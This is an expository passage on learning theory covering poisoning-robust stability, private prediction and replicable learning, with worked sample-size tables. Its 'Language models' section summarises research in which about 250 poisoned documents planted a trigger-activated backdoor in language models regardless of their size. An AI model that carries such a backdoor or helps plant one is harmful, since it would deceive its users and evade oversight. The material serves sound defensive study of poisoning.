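The same calculation shows that uniform stability lowers accuracy on small groups in the data. Suppose 10% of test inputs belong to types that appear exactly once in the training sample, and nothing else in the sample helps predict their labels. A single example can move a 0.01-stable learner's answer by only one percentage point, so the learner is close to guessing on these inputs. Its overall accuracy is about 5 points lower than that of a learner that memorized the examples and got these inputs right. Dagan and Feldman cite a 2019 result of Feldman's that uniformly stable learners are inherently worse than others on data with many rare types.

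### Why voting does better than uniform stability allows

The two lower bounds seem to conflict with partition and vote. The previous section used uniform stability to derive a guarantee against an attacker, α + ηnγ, which is of order √(dη) at best. This limit holds even for realizable data, because Dagan and Feldman's bound still requires nγ to be at least of order d/α. Yet partition and vote has an error of order dη on such data. With d = 10 and η = 0.00001, ignoring constants, the guarantee from uniform stability is 0.01, while the error of partition and vote is 0.0001.

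This is because ηnγ has to cover the most fragile possible sample. For the vote on 101 of 10,000 tosses, ηnγ is 0.08, which is how far a hundred alterations move the answer on an evenly split sample. If the coin always lands on 1, changing the vote requires a majority of the 101 drawn tosses to be altered ones. Only 1% of all tosses are altered, so the probability of this is below 10^(−70). So λ is practically 0 on this source, while the guarantee through γ is still 0.08. The lower bound applies to the guarantee, and a uniformly stable learner may be much harder to attack on realizable data than its γ guarantees.

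Partition and vote is the extreme case, with γ = 1, as for any useful deterministic learner. Changing a few training examples can flip its prediction only when the vote is nearly tied. Noisy sources produce near ties all the time, which is why the two kinds of stability lead to the same rate for such sources.

| Constants and logarithms dropped | Realizable data | Noisy data |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible excess error under attack | dη | √(dη) |
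| Best guarantee through uniform stability | √(dη) | √(dη) |
| The same for d = 10, η = 0.00001 | 0.0001 and 0.01 | 0.01 and 0.01 |

A defender whose labels are almost noise-free should measure or bound λ directly, because deriving it from γ can overstate the risk a hundredfold.

### How many examples stability takes

The table gives the number of examples a learner needs for d = 10 and an excess error of α = 0.05, with constants and logarithms dropped. Subset training means training on one random part of the data.

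| Uniform stability γ | Realizable data, d/(γα) | Noisy data, d/(γα) + d/α² | Noisy data with subset training, d/(γα²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no requirement | 200 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.05 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 80,000 |
| 0.01 | 20,000 | 24,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.001 | 200,000 | 204,000 | 4,000,000 |

Stability at γ = α only doubles the amount of noisy data needed in the second row, and Dagan and Feldman call it essentially free. Below that level, the extra data needed grows in proportion to 1/γ.

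On realizable data stability is not free at any useful level. Learning alone takes only 200 examples here, and requiring γ = 0.05 multiplies that by twenty. Subset training already achieves the best possible number in this case, so the cleverer algorithm has an advantage only when labels are noisy. At γ = 0.001 that advantage is a factor of about twenty. (Private prediction has nearly the same price on noisy data, as Li and colleagues have shown. Replicability, which compares entirely fresh samples, has a different one.)

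Stability that requires no extra data or loss of accuracy is also weak. With γ = 0.05, changing one person's record can shift the probability of an answer by five percentage points, and after 20 changed records, or 0.25% of 8,000 examples, the guarantee no longer limits the shift. This level of stability is also weak for the older purpose of uniform stability, which was to keep training error close to true error. *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (2026) gives a learner whose true error exceeds its training error by an amount on the order of γ ln(1/δ) with probability δ. At γ = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is 0.23, ignoring constants. The learner is deterministic and predicts numbers, so the example does not settle what happens for randomized classifiers, but it rules out a better general theorem.

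### Constants and running time

The theorems determine how the excess error grows with d and η but leave its actual size very uncertain. For dη = 0.0001, the published bounds of Chornomaz and colleagues put the best excess error under attack between 0.00028 and 3.7, a factor of 13,000. The nine-coin argument raises the lower bound to about 0.0035 in large samples, and the count for thresholds in the previous section lowers the upper bound to 0.09, which still leaves a factor of about 26. The general theory cannot yet determine whether a budget of one example in 10,000 reduces accuracy by half a percentage point or by nine.

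The lower bounds hold even for a learner with unlimited computing power. The learners that achieve the upper bounds differ in running time. On realizable data, partition and vote takes about as long as training a model on each block, but on noisy data the learner that meets the bound has to list a whole cover. Dagan and Feldman leave open whether a general stable method can run about as fast as ordinary training.

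Measuring the stability of a single prediction can be just as hard. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who can only change labels. They prove that finding the minimum number of label changes needed to flip the prediction for one test point is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Their method instead computes lower and upper bounds on that number.

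### Correct labels and more than two labels

Adding examples can also reduce accuracy, even when every label is correct. In *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026) consider an adversary who sees n clean examples, but not the test point, and then adds correctly labelled inputs of his choice. By adding n examples, he can raise the average error of the one-inclusion graph algorithm on a class with d = 1 from about 1/n to 1/4.

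This training method gives partition and vote its guarantee of 42dη. The guarantee still holds because it treats every altered block as lost and relies only on the untouched ones. But it does not cover additions large enough to reach most of the blocks, even if the added examples are correctly labeled.

Larsen and colleagues show that simpler training does better here. A learner that returns any rule with no training errors has an average error of order d ln(n/d)/n, however many correctly labelled examples the adversary adds. The true rule always fits such a sample, and the clean examples are enough to eliminate rules far from the true one. This error is larger than the best error on clean data, d/n, by a logarithmic factor. Whether any learner can avoid that factor against this adversary is an open question.

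All the bounds in this section are for two labels, but some extend easily to more. When the number of labels is finite, the Natarajan dimension replaces the VC dimension. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can choose freely between two particular labels for each input. An attacker can run the coin arguments on those pairs of labels, and a learner that answers with a third label is wrong, so the lower bounds still hold. The proof that partition and vote has at most six times the error of one block doesn't depend on the number of labels, so that bound also holds.

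The cover is harder to extend to multi-class learning. Exponential sampling depends on training error being close to true error for all rules at once, and with infinitely many labels it may not be. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) recounts that a finite Natarajan dimension is then not enough for learning, and that the DS dimension determines whether a class can be learned. It also credits work from 2026 with determining how many examples multi-class learning takes without a stability requirement. Larsen and colleagues leave open whether any multi-class learner has an error that goes to zero when the added examples are honestly labelled.

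### Language models

Generative models fit the theory least well. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes experiments on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers inserted documents meant to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. About 250 documents worked similarly well on every model, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data, which made the attacker's share η far smaller.

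The theorems describe the best possible learner, and ordinary training of a language model may not come close to it. Even a small λ would not protect against this attack, because λ is an average over test points from the data source, and a trigger that nobody uses in ordinary text contributes nothing to that average. Such a trigger is an extreme case of the rare input in the lower bound for realizable data. The clean data contain no evidence about it, so the attacker has none to outweigh. Uniform stability does cover every input, and at level γ it would ensure that 250 documents move the probability of any one answer by at most 250γ. With γ = 0.0001 that is 2.5 percentage points, but in the classification setting above, with d = 10 and α = 0.05, such a γ already requires two million examples.

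Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measure overall damage rather than the effect on one answer. They trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether a share ε of the training text was corrupted, and compared how well the two predicted clean text. The drop in quality grew roughly as a non-integer power of ε. This is surprising because they also prove that smooth dependence on ε would make the exponent 2. The clean model minimizes the error on clean text, so a small change of size ε raises that error by only about ε².

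The explanation relies on heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. Ignoring extremes during training loses some of that information, but keeping them gives corrupted examples more influence. In an exactly solvable regression model, the best compromise gives an exponent of q/(q + 2) when the number of dimensions grows with the number of examples, and 2 − 2/q when data are plentiful, where q is larger for lighter tails. For q = 3 the exponents are 0.6 and 1.33, so halving the share of corrupted data removes about 34% of the damage in the first case and 60% in the second. For targeted attacks on a classifier, the rates in this section imply that halving η removes 29% of the unavoidable excess error on noisy data and 50% on realizable data.

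## Predictions that also protect the privacy of each training example

Uniform stability limits how far one training example can move the probability of an answer, but even a small change in probability can reveal whose record is in the data. Suppose a hospital's model answers 1 on a certain input with probability 0.01 if a particular patient's record is in the training sample, and with probability 0 otherwise. Uniform stability with γ = 0.01 allows this difference, but anyone who sees the model answer 1 on that input knows for certain that the patient's record is in the sample.

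Private prediction rules this out by limiting the ratio of the two probabilities. Dwork and Feldman (2018), in *Privacy-preserving Prediction*, proposed it for services that keep their model to themselves and only answer questions, as credit bureaus do. A learner A gives (ε, δ)-private predictions if, for any two samples S and S′ that differ in one example, any input x and any label y,

Pr( A(S)(x) = y ) ≤ e^ε · Pr( A(S′)(x) = y ) + δ.

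The probability is over the learner's random choices, which must be kept secret. When ε = 0, the factor e^ε is 1, and the condition is exactly uniform stability with γ = δ. When δ = 0, the condition limits only the ratio of the two probabilities. The hospital's model then fails for every ε, because e^ε times 0 is still 0, which is less than 0.01.

A positive δ allows some of these cases again, so a useful δ is far below 1/n. For example, the learner that copies the label of a random training example is 1/n-uniformly stable, so δ = 1/n permits it. If only one of 10,000 examples has the label 1, the learner answers 1 with probability 0.0001, and each such answer exposes that example. Over 10,000 questions with fresh randomness, the probability of at least one such answer is 63%.

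The parameter ε limits how much an observer can learn about any training example from one prediction. Suppose an observer thinks the sample is equally likely to contain Ann's record or someone else's in its place. With δ = 0, seeing one prediction can raise the probability they give to Ann's record from 50% to at most 52.5% when ε = 0.1, and to at most about 73% when ε = 1. Private predictions are also stable. With two labels and δ = 0, replacing one example can change the probability of either label by at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is about 0.05 for ε = 0.1.

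### Flipping a stable learner's answers

A stable learner becomes private if it sometimes gives the wrong answer on purpose. Dagan and Feldman take a learner that is uniformly stable at level εα and reverse its answer with probability α. Each label then has a probability of at least α, however sure the learner was. One example can still move that probability by at most εα, so it multiplies it by at most

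(α + εα)/α = 1 + ε ≤ e^ε.

With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the learner has to be 0.005-stable. Suppose one example raises the probability of a label from 0 to 0.005, so the ratio of the two probabilities is infinite. After the random flips, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.0545. Their ratio is now 1.09, which is below the permitted e^0.1 ≈ 1.105.

The flips add at most α to the error, so the excess error is at most 2α. The larger drawback is the amount of data needed, because setting γ = εα in the sample size for uniform stability changes its first term from d/(γα) to d/(α²ε).

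### A softer vote for data without noise

On realizable data, partition and vote needs only a new last step to make its predictions private. Dwork and Feldman's learner draws a label with probability proportional to e^(εc/2), where c is the number of the r models that vote for that label, instead of returning the majority label. Replacing one training example changes at most one vote, so the odds between the two labels change by a factor of at most e^ε, and so does the probability of either label.

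Li and colleagues use r = 6 ln(4/α)/ε models, each with an error of at most α/4. By Markov's inequality, the inputs on which more than a third of the models are wrong make up at most a 3α/4 fraction of all inputs. On the other inputs, the correct label leads by at least r/3 votes, so the learner draws the wrong label with probability at most e^(−εr/6) = α/4. The total error is at most α.

This takes on the order of d/(αε) examples, up to logarithmic factors. Dwork and Feldman prove that no private predictor can do this with fewer, even if δ is as large as ε/3. The factors left out of the formula are large, though. For α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the learner trains 263 models, each with an error of at most 1.25%. With d = 10, each model needs on the order of 800 examples, for a total of 210,000, while d/(αε) is only 2,000.

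### Seven years of bounds for noisy data

Voting works poorly on noisy labels, so Dwork and Feldman average the r models' answers, add random noise to the average and answer 1 with the resulting probability. Changing one example moves the average by at most 1/r, so hiding its influence requires noise of size 1/(rε). To keep the noise below α, the learner needs r = 1/(αε) models, each trained on about d/α² examples, for a total of about d/(α³ε) examples.

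The table shows how later work reduced this number. The figures are for α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, without constants and logarithms.

| Method | Examples needed | d = 10 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging with noise (2018) | d/(α³ε) | 800,000 | 8,000,000 |
| Stable learner with flipped answers (2020) | d/(α²ε) | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| Relabelling, scored by training error (2020) | d²/(αε) + d/α² | 24,000 | 2,040,000 |
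| Relabelling, with a new score (2025) | d/(αε) + d/α² | 6,000 | 60,000 |
| No privacy | d/α² | 4,000 | 40,000 |

Dagan and Feldman introduced both 2020 methods. Relabelling is better than flipping only when d is below about 1/α, which is 20 in this example. In 2025, Li and colleagues removed the extra factor of d, and their bound matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. With this bound, a single private prediction needs about as much data as a uniformly stable prediction with γ = ε.

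### How the relabelling works

Relabelling turns noisy data into realizable data. The learner picks a good rule, overwrites some of the training labels with that rule's answers, and hands the result to the soft vote, which works well on data without noise. The algorithm of Li and colleagues has six steps:

1. Draw a random subset T with a share ε of the examples. Call the rest W.
2. List one rule for every way in which the class can label the inputs in T.
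3. Score each listed rule h. For every rule f in the class, add the share of T on which h and f disagree to the error of f on W. The score is the smallest of these sums.
4. Pick a listed rule by exponential sampling, which favors low scores.
5. Replace the labels in T with those of the picked rule.
6. Answer x with the soft vote of models trained on parts of T, with the vote's own privacy parameter set to 1.

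Suppose one training example changes. It lies in W with probability 1 − ε. If it does, the list stays the same and each score moves by at most 1/|W|, so the probability of picking any rule changes by a factor of at most e^ε. The later steps use only T and the picked rule, so they reveal nothing more about the example.

The changed example lies in T with probability ε, and then the whole list of rules may change. The proof matches each rule on the old list with the rules on the new list that label the other inputs of T the same way. Matched rules have nearly equal scores, and they produce relabelled subsets that differ in one example. The probability of an answer can then change by a factor of up to 4e², or about 30. This happens in only a share ε of the draws, so it adds about 30ε to the overall ratio. For an actual privacy guarantee of 0.1, the proof therefore requires running the algorithm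 with ε at about 0.003. T still needs the same number of examples, so the first term of the sample size grows about thirtyfold.

The score in step 3 avoids the factor of d. Two rules may label all but one of the inputs in T identically and still disagree everywhere on W. If the learner scored rules by their training error on the whole sample, these two could have very different scores, and replacing one example in T could change which rule it chooses. The score in step 3 prevents this because it depends on h only through h's labels on T. Dagan and Feldman kept the training error as the score and made T larger, about d²/α examples instead of d/α, so that rules which agree on T rarely disagree elsewhere.

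The two terms of the bound come from the two parts of the sample, T and W. T must contain about d/α examples and makes up a fraction ε of the data, so the full sample needs about d/(αε). W supplies the d/α² examples that any learner needs on noisy labels. Earlier versions of the algorithm discarded W. The list in step 2 is as long as the cover in exponential sampling, so this algorithm is also practical only for very simple classes.

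### Releasing the whole model

A company that publishes its model, or ships it inside an app, needs a stronger guarantee. Outsiders can then read off every answer, so the inequality has to hold for the rule as a whole: the probability that the learner returns a rule from any given set may change by at most a factor e^ε, plus δ. (This kind of privacy is also closely tied to replicability, the subject of the next section.)

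Thresholds show how much harder this is. Suppose a learner with δ = 0 must return a threshold on a line of N points. For each pair of neighbouring points, some data source produces only those two, labelled 0 and 1, and the learner has to put its threshold between them. Suppose that, given n examples, it does so with probability at least 1/2 on every such source. Any sample can be turned into any other by at most n replacements, so on one fixed sample the learner must choose each of the N − 1 gaps with probability at least e^(−εn)/2. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so n is at least ln((N − 1)/2)/ε. For ε = 0.1 and a million points, this bound is about 131 examples, and it grows without limit as N increases.

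With a positive δ, the number of examples needed grows extremely slowly with N. Yan (2025), in *An Õptimal Differentially Private PAC Learner for Concept Classes*, recounts that thresholds then take about log* N examples, where log* N is the number of times one must take the logarithm, starting from N, to reach 1 or less. For N = 10^100 and base-2 logarithms, log* N is 5. But log* N has no upper limit, so no finite sample is enough on an unbounded line, even though d = 1.

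Private prediction avoids the problem because the learner never has to release the threshold. To predict the label of a point x, Dwork and Feldman's algorithm for thresholds starts with a probability of 1/2 of answering 1. It goes through the examples below x in increasing order, raising the probability by a factor of roughly e^ε for each label 1 and lowering it by the same factor for each 0, while keeping it between α and 1 − α. It then answers 1 with the final probability. With at least 12 ln(2/α)/(αε) examples, its average error is at most e^ε times the sum of α and the best threshold's error. For α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, that is about 8,900 examples, regardless of the length of the line.

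For other classes, the number of examples needed to release a model privately depends on the Littlestone dimension L, the number of mistakes that the best learner can be forced to make when examples arrive one at a time. Yan proved that about log* L examples are enough for every class with d = 1. Several researchers conjectured that a number polynomial in d and log* L would be enough for all classes. In November 2026, Stemmer and Tsfadia disproved this in *Refuting the Log-Star Conjecture for Private Learning* by constructing classes with d = 2 that need on the order of L log L examples at ε = 1 and δ = n^(−1.1). Moran and Yan had shown a month earlier that this many examples are always enough when the accuracy and ε are fixed and δ shrinks polynomially.

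In the construction of Stemmer and Tsfadia, the examples come from a hidden chain of m = L − 2 nested sets, and each example identifies only one of them. Anyone with an accurate model can use it to name an element of the largest set, and that element must have entered the chain at some level. If the examples from that level were blanked out, the chance of naming such an element would be at most 1/(m + 1)^4. With ε = 1, restoring k examples raises this chance by a factor of at most about e^k, so k must be of order log m, and there are m levels to cover. The number of examples needed to predict one label privately on the same classes depends on d = 2, not on L.

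A similar gap appears when examples arrive in a stream. *Private online learning and prediction for Littlestone classes* (Sanyal, 2026) proves that a private learner that publishes its current rule before each of T examples must make on the order of (log T)^(2/3) mistakes on some noise-free stream, if L is at least 2 and δ is small enough. A learner that releases only its predictions can keep its expected number of mistakes below a bound that does not depend on T, although the known bound is doubly exponential in L².

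### Answering many questions

The bounds for private prediction cover a single answer, and every further answer reveals a little more about the training data. If each of T answers is ε-private, the simplest argument shows that the whole set is Tε-private. A sharper theorem reduces this to roughly ε√(2T ln(1/δ)) if a small δ is allowed. For 10,000 answers and δ = 10^(−6), the privacy parameter grows 526-fold instead of 10,000-fold. Keeping the total fixed then means dividing each answer's ε by 526. On realizable data that takes 526 times as many examples, so the sample size grows like d√T.

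On many questions, however, nearly all the models in a vote agree, so changing one training example does not change the outcome. *Model-Agnostic Private Learning via Stability* (Bassily, Thakkar and Thakurta, 2018) presents a method that uses almost none of the privacy budget on these questions and saves it for those where the models disagree. With n examples, the method answers about (n/d)^(4/3) questions on realizable data with an error of about (d/n)^(2/3). For d = 10 and n = 100,000, leaving out constants and logarithms, it answers 215,000 questions with an error of 0.2%, compared with 0.01% without privacy. On noisy data, the same sample is enough for only about 1,600 questions, with an excess error of 2.5%.

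Bassily and colleagues also show how a learner with public unlabelled inputs can answer any number of questions without further privacy loss. The learner labels the inputs privately and trains a new model on them, and the company can then publish that model. This does not contradict the impossibility result for thresholds, because that result treats the inputs as private too.

Without public inputs, the number of hard questions limits how many questions the learner can answer. *Private Prediction via Shrinkage* (Yan, 2026) keeps the number of hard questions small by removing rules from the class. The learner trains a model on each of many blocks of training data. When the models split on a question, the learner answers with a fair coin flip and discards every rule that gives the other answer. It then retrains the model on each block, using only the remaining rules.

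If all T questions are fixed in advance, the rules in a class of VC dimension d give at most about T^d different sets of answers. Each coin flip has at least an even chance of eliminating half of the remaining sets. After about d log T hard questions, only one set is left, the models agree on every later question, and the privacy loss stops growing. A coin flip may discard the true rule, but at least one model gave the answer that the coin chose, so a rule almost as accurate remains. The error grows a little with each hard question, and the blocks have to be larger to compensate.

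The table compares the known sample sizes for T questions on realizable data, with the accuracy, ε and a positive δ held fixed. It omits constants and, for the shrinkage method, lower-order logarithmic factors.

| Questions | Labelled examples |
|---|---|
| Any, including ones that react to earlier answers | d√T |
| All handed over before the first answer | d log T |
| Drawn from the same source as the training data | d^1.5 |
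| Fixed in advance but revealed one by one (shrinkage) | d^3.5 (log T)^3.5 |
| Reacting to earlier answers, linear classifiers on m features (shrinkage) | m^5.5 log T |

For linear classifiers, the learner keeps only the rules whose boundary passes through the input of each hard question. Each new hard question removes one dimension from the set of possible rules, so there are at most m + 1 of them, even if an attacker chooses each one after seeing the earlier answers. It is not known whether a similar bound holds for every class against such an attacker.

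The shrinkage bounds improve on d√T only for very large numbers of questions. With d = 10 and natural logarithms, and ignoring constants, the general bound becomes smaller than d√T at about 10^16 questions. The bound for linear classifiers on ten features does so at about 10^12.

*Private Everlasting Prediction* (2023) shows that a service that answers questions without end cannot use one fixed rule for all of them, because outsiders could ask about every input and reconstruct the rule, which amounts to releasing the model. Changing the rule over time doesn't help if the service relies only on its original training sample, because it then needs as many examples as a learner that publishes its model. For thresholds on an unbounded line, no finite sample is enough, so the service has to learn from the questions themselves.

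## Predictions that survive a fresh sample

The guarantees so far compare two samples that share most of their examples. A company that rebuilds its model each year from that year's customers may have two samples that share none, and uniform stability then gives no meaningful bound. Every useful learner has a γ of at least 1/n, so after n replacements the bound nγ allows any probability to change by 1. But the two samples come from the same source, so with enough data they will be similar. Replicability guarantees that the learner then returns the same output.

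Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, introduced the definition. (They switched to the word "replicability" in later work.) A learner A is ρ-replicable if, for every data source,

Pr( A(S; r) = A(S′; r) ) ≥ 1 − ρ,

where S and S′ are independent samples and r stands for the learner's coins, which both runs share. The equality is between whole rules, so the two runs must agree on every input.

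A coin-tossing example shows why the runs share r. Suppose the learner returns the majority of 10,000 tosses. If the coin is fair, two fresh samples give opposite majorities half the time. Now suppose the learner applies the common threshold to the tosses themselves. It draws a cutoff at random between 0.4 and 0.6, keeps it for both runs, and answers 1 when the share of ones is above it. The shares in two samples differ by about 0.0056 on average, so the cutoff falls between them, and the answers differ, with probability 0.0056/0.2, or about 3%. The random cutoff makes the learner less accurate. On a coin with p = 0.55, it picks the wrong side a quarter of the time. Making ρ small also takes more data. Impagliazzo and colleagues prove that deciding whether a coin's bias is at least α above or at least α below one half takes on the order of 1/(α²ρ²) tosses, or 1/ρ² times as many as without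 replicability.

### Why thresholds have no replicable learner

Replicability rules out one of the simplest classes, the thresholds on a line. The proof uses differential privacy, the version of privacy that protects a learner's whole rule and not only one answer. Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues (2023), in *Stability is Stable*, turn any replicable learner into a private one:

1. Draw the coins r once, and split the data into about ln(1/δ)/ε separate samples.
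2. Run the learner on each sample with the same r. Most runs return the same rule.
3. Pick the most common rule with a private selection method.

Each training example belongs to one run, so changing an example changes at most one of the returned rules, and the most common rule is returned far more often than any other. A replicable learner for thresholds would therefore give a private one, but no finite sample is enough to learn thresholds privately on an unbounded line, as the previous section explained. *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* (2018) proves this limit.

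The coin learner succeeds because it rounds to a cutoff in a known range. A threshold learner could try to round its threshold to a random grid, but the right spacing depends on how the inputs are spread out, and on an unbounded line they can cluster at any scale. Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye (2026), in *Approximate Replicability in Learning*, note that every learnable class has a replicable learner if the learner knows the distribution of the inputs.

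Whether a class has a replicable learner depends on its Littlestone dimension L, the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best learner. The opponent names one input at a time and declares its label after the learner guesses, but some rule in the class must fit all the declared labels. For thresholds, the opponent names the middle input, declares the guess wrong, and repeats this in the remaining half. This forces 19 mistakes on a million points and any number on the whole line. The 2018 paper shows that a class needs a finite L to have a private learner, and therefore to have a replicable one. *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) shows that every class with finite L has a private learner.

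Bun and colleagues also convert private learners into replicable ones if the number of possible outputs is finite, but the conversion roughly squares the sample size. A private learner that uses a random n out of n′ examples has a privacy parameter of about n/n′. To make its output distribution nearly the same on two fresh samples, this parameter has to be below about 1/√n′, so n′ must be around n². The two runs can then use their shared coins to draw the same rule from both distributions. Moran and Yan's private learner needs about L log L examples at fixed accuracy, so the conversion turns it into a replicable learner that needs about L² examples, up to logarithmic factors, on any finite set of inputs. Bun and colleagues prove that a square is unavoidable on noisy data, where every class requires on the order of d² examples.

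The conversion can also be very slow. Bun and colleagues describe a task where the sample consists of encryptions of one secret bit, and any encryption of that bit is a correct answer. A private algorithm can pick a random example and scramble it into a new encryption of the same bit, which some schemes allow without the secret key. A fast replicable algorithm would return one standard encryption for samples of 0 and another for samples of 1. Anyone could then decrypt a bit by scrambling its encryption many times, running the algorithm on the results and comparing the output with the two standard encryptions. Under common cryptographic assumptions, no fast replicable algorithm for this task exists.

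### Agreement at one input

A loan applicant doesn't need two models to agree on every possible applicant. Hopkins and colleagues define pointwise replicability for this case, modelled on private prediction. A learner has it at level ρ if, for every source and every fixed input x,

Pr( A(S; r)(x) ≠ A(S′; r)(x) ) < ρ.

The two rules may differ somewhere in almost every pair of runs, as long as they rarely differ at any particular x. The first attempt works with any training method. It splits the data into T parts, trains a model on each, and compares the share of models that answer 1 at x with a random cutoff, as in the earlier sections, but it draws a separate cutoff r(x) for each input instead of one for all inputs.

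The share at x has variance at most 1/(4T), so the shares in two runs differ by at most 1/√(2T) on average. The probability that the cutoff falls between them has the same bound, which is 0.1 with 50 models. Each model needs about d/α² examples to be accurate on noisy data, so the total is on the order of d/(ρ²α²). Leaving out constants and logarithms, that is 400,000 examples for d = 10, α = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1.

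Deriving the same guarantee from uniform stability takes more data. For a learner with uniform stability γ, the effects of n independent examples partly cancel, so its answers on two fresh samples differ with probability at most γ√(n/2) when both runs share a threshold. Keeping this below ρ requires a γ of about ρ/√n. Dagan and Feldman's learner needs a sample size on the order of d²/(ρ²α²) to reach such a γ, or 4,000,000 in the example.

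The averaging attempt's error, averaged over the cutoffs, equals the average error of the T models, so the attempt is already a solution if accuracy on average is enough. Hopkins and colleagues require the excess error to stay below α except with a small probability, and the attempt can fail this requirement. An anonymous reviewer of an earlier version supplied a counterexample. A source produces two inputs equally often and always labels them 1. The class has two rules, each wrong on exactly one of the inputs, so the best rule has error 0.5. A training method may return either rule, and about half of the models then answer 1 at each input. The two cutoffs are independent, so with probability about 1/4 the learner answers 0 on both inputs and is always wrong. Its excess error is then 0.5, however much data it has.

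If no input is common, the lucky and unlucky cutoffs average out. For example, if every input has a probability of at most 0.1%, the error exceeds its average by more than 0.05 in fewer than 1% of draws. The repair therefore treats frequent inputs, those with a probability above roughly α², separately:

1. Draw a batch of examples and list the inputs in it.
2. Estimate the frequency of each listed input from a second batch, and keep those above a random cutoff that both runs share. An input then stays on the list in one run and not the other with probability at most ρ.
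3. For each input still on the list, decide the label with a replicable coin test, such as the random cutoff on the share of ones.
4. For all other inputs, use the averaging attempt.

The third step is expensive. At α = 0.05, an input counts as frequent from a probability of about 0.25%. Testing its label takes on the order of 1/(α²ρ²) = 40,000 examples of that one input, so the whole sample has to contain 16,000,000. In general, the extra term is 1/(ρ²α⁴), and the total is

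d/(ρ²α²) + 1/(ρ²α⁴).

Here the extra term is forty times the main term, although Hopkins and colleagues call it comparatively negligible unless α is very small. It is the larger term whenever d is below 1/α², which is 400 at α = 0.05 and 25 at α = 0.2. On realizable data the total falls to d/(ρ²α) + 1/(ρ²α²), or 20,000 + 40,000 examples. The extra term disappears if one knows that no input is frequent, because the first three steps are then unnecessary.

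No learner can avoid the main term. The proof uses d equally common inputs, each with a label that leans slightly towards 0 or 1. The labels of one input are tosses of a coin, and the task is to find which way the coin leans. Nothing in the data distinguishes this input from the others, so a learner that is accurate overall almost always predicts it correctly too. The learner therefore finds the coin's lean replicably, which takes 1/(α²ρ²) tosses. Only one example in d is a toss of that coin, so the learner needs d times as many examples. Whether the extra term is also necessary is an open question.

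Using a separate cutoff for every input is difficult in practice because an infinite set of inputs requires infinitely many coins. However, the runs need only the cutoffs for inputs that someone asks about. Hopkins and colleagues also give a version with finitely many coins, but its bound is d/(ρ⁴α⁷) examples, or about 10^14 in the running example.

### Agreement on most inputs, or with shared unlabelled data

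Pointwise replicability does not ensure that many answers match at once. If a hundred particular answers must all match with probability 0.9, the simplest method is to allow each a mismatch probability of ρ = 0.001, which takes 10,000 times as much data as ρ = 0.1. *Replicable Composition* (2026) proves that this quadratic growth in data with the number of answers is unavoidable when the questions are separate estimation problems, each asked after the previous one is answered.

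Hopkins and colleagues define a weaker requirement, approximate replicability, under which, with probability at least 1 − ρ, the two rules disagree on at most a share ρ of the source's inputs. A pointwise guarantee at level ρ² implies this, because the rules then disagree on at most a share ρ² of the inputs on average, and by Markov's inequality the share exceeds ρ with probability at most ρ. But this approach raises the main term to d/(ρ⁴α²), or 40,000,000 examples. A direct construction brings it back to d/(ρ²α²) by labelling the most common inputs identically in both runs and allowing a few disagreements among the rest.

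On realizable data, accuracy already guarantees much of this agreement, because two rules that each err on at most 5% of inputs disagree on at most 10%. Thresholds have no replicable learner, but they do have an approximately replicable one. Even with noisy labels, it needs on the order of 1/(ρ²α²) examples, or 40,000 in the running example.

Hopkins and colleagues also define semi-replicable learning, in which both runs must return exactly the same rule but may share a pool of unlabelled inputs. The learner uses the pool to build a cover, which gives both runs the same finite list of candidate rules. Each run then chooses from the list with a replicable learner for finite classes. This takes about d/α shared inputs and d²/(ρ²α²) labelled examples per run. Up to logarithmic factors, every class needs that many labelled examples, and some classes need that many shared inputs.

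The table gives the known sample sizes on noisy data for d = 10, α = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, omitting constant and logarithmic factors.

| What must match in the two runs | Examples per run | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed input, with accuracy on average | d/(ρ²α²) | 400,000 |
| One fixed input, with accuracy in nearly every run | d/(ρ²α²) + 1/(ρ²α⁴) | 16,400,000 |
| At least 90% of inputs | d/(ρ²α²) + 1/(ρ²α⁴) + 1/(ρ⁴α²) + 1/ρ⁵ | 20,500,000 |
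| The whole rule, with 200 shared unlabelled inputs | d²/(ρ²α²) | 4,000,000 |

The strictest guarantee in the table takes fewer examples than the two above it, as it does whenever d is below 1/α, which is 20 here. For a simple class, a team that can share a few hundred unlabelled inputs should therefore consider the last option first. For a richer class, that option becomes impractical because the learner has to search the whole cover.

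### Why the two runs must share their coins

Without shared randomness r, no learner can repeat its output reliably, however much data it has. The argument that every deterministic learner has a bad coin applies here too. On some coin the learner answers 1 exactly half the time, so two independent runs agree only half the time. Sharing r removes the problem because only a few values of r are bad for any given coin.

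Global stability measures how often a learner can output the same rule on fresh samples without shared randomness. It is the largest g for which some learner, on every source, outputs one particular accurate rule with probability at least g. The concept comes from the work on private learning described above. *The Role of Randomness in Stability* shows that g is at most one half for any non-trivial task. In *Replicability and stability in learning*, Chase, Moran and Yehudayoff (2023) prove that g is exactly 1/d for the class of all labellings of d points, even without label noise.

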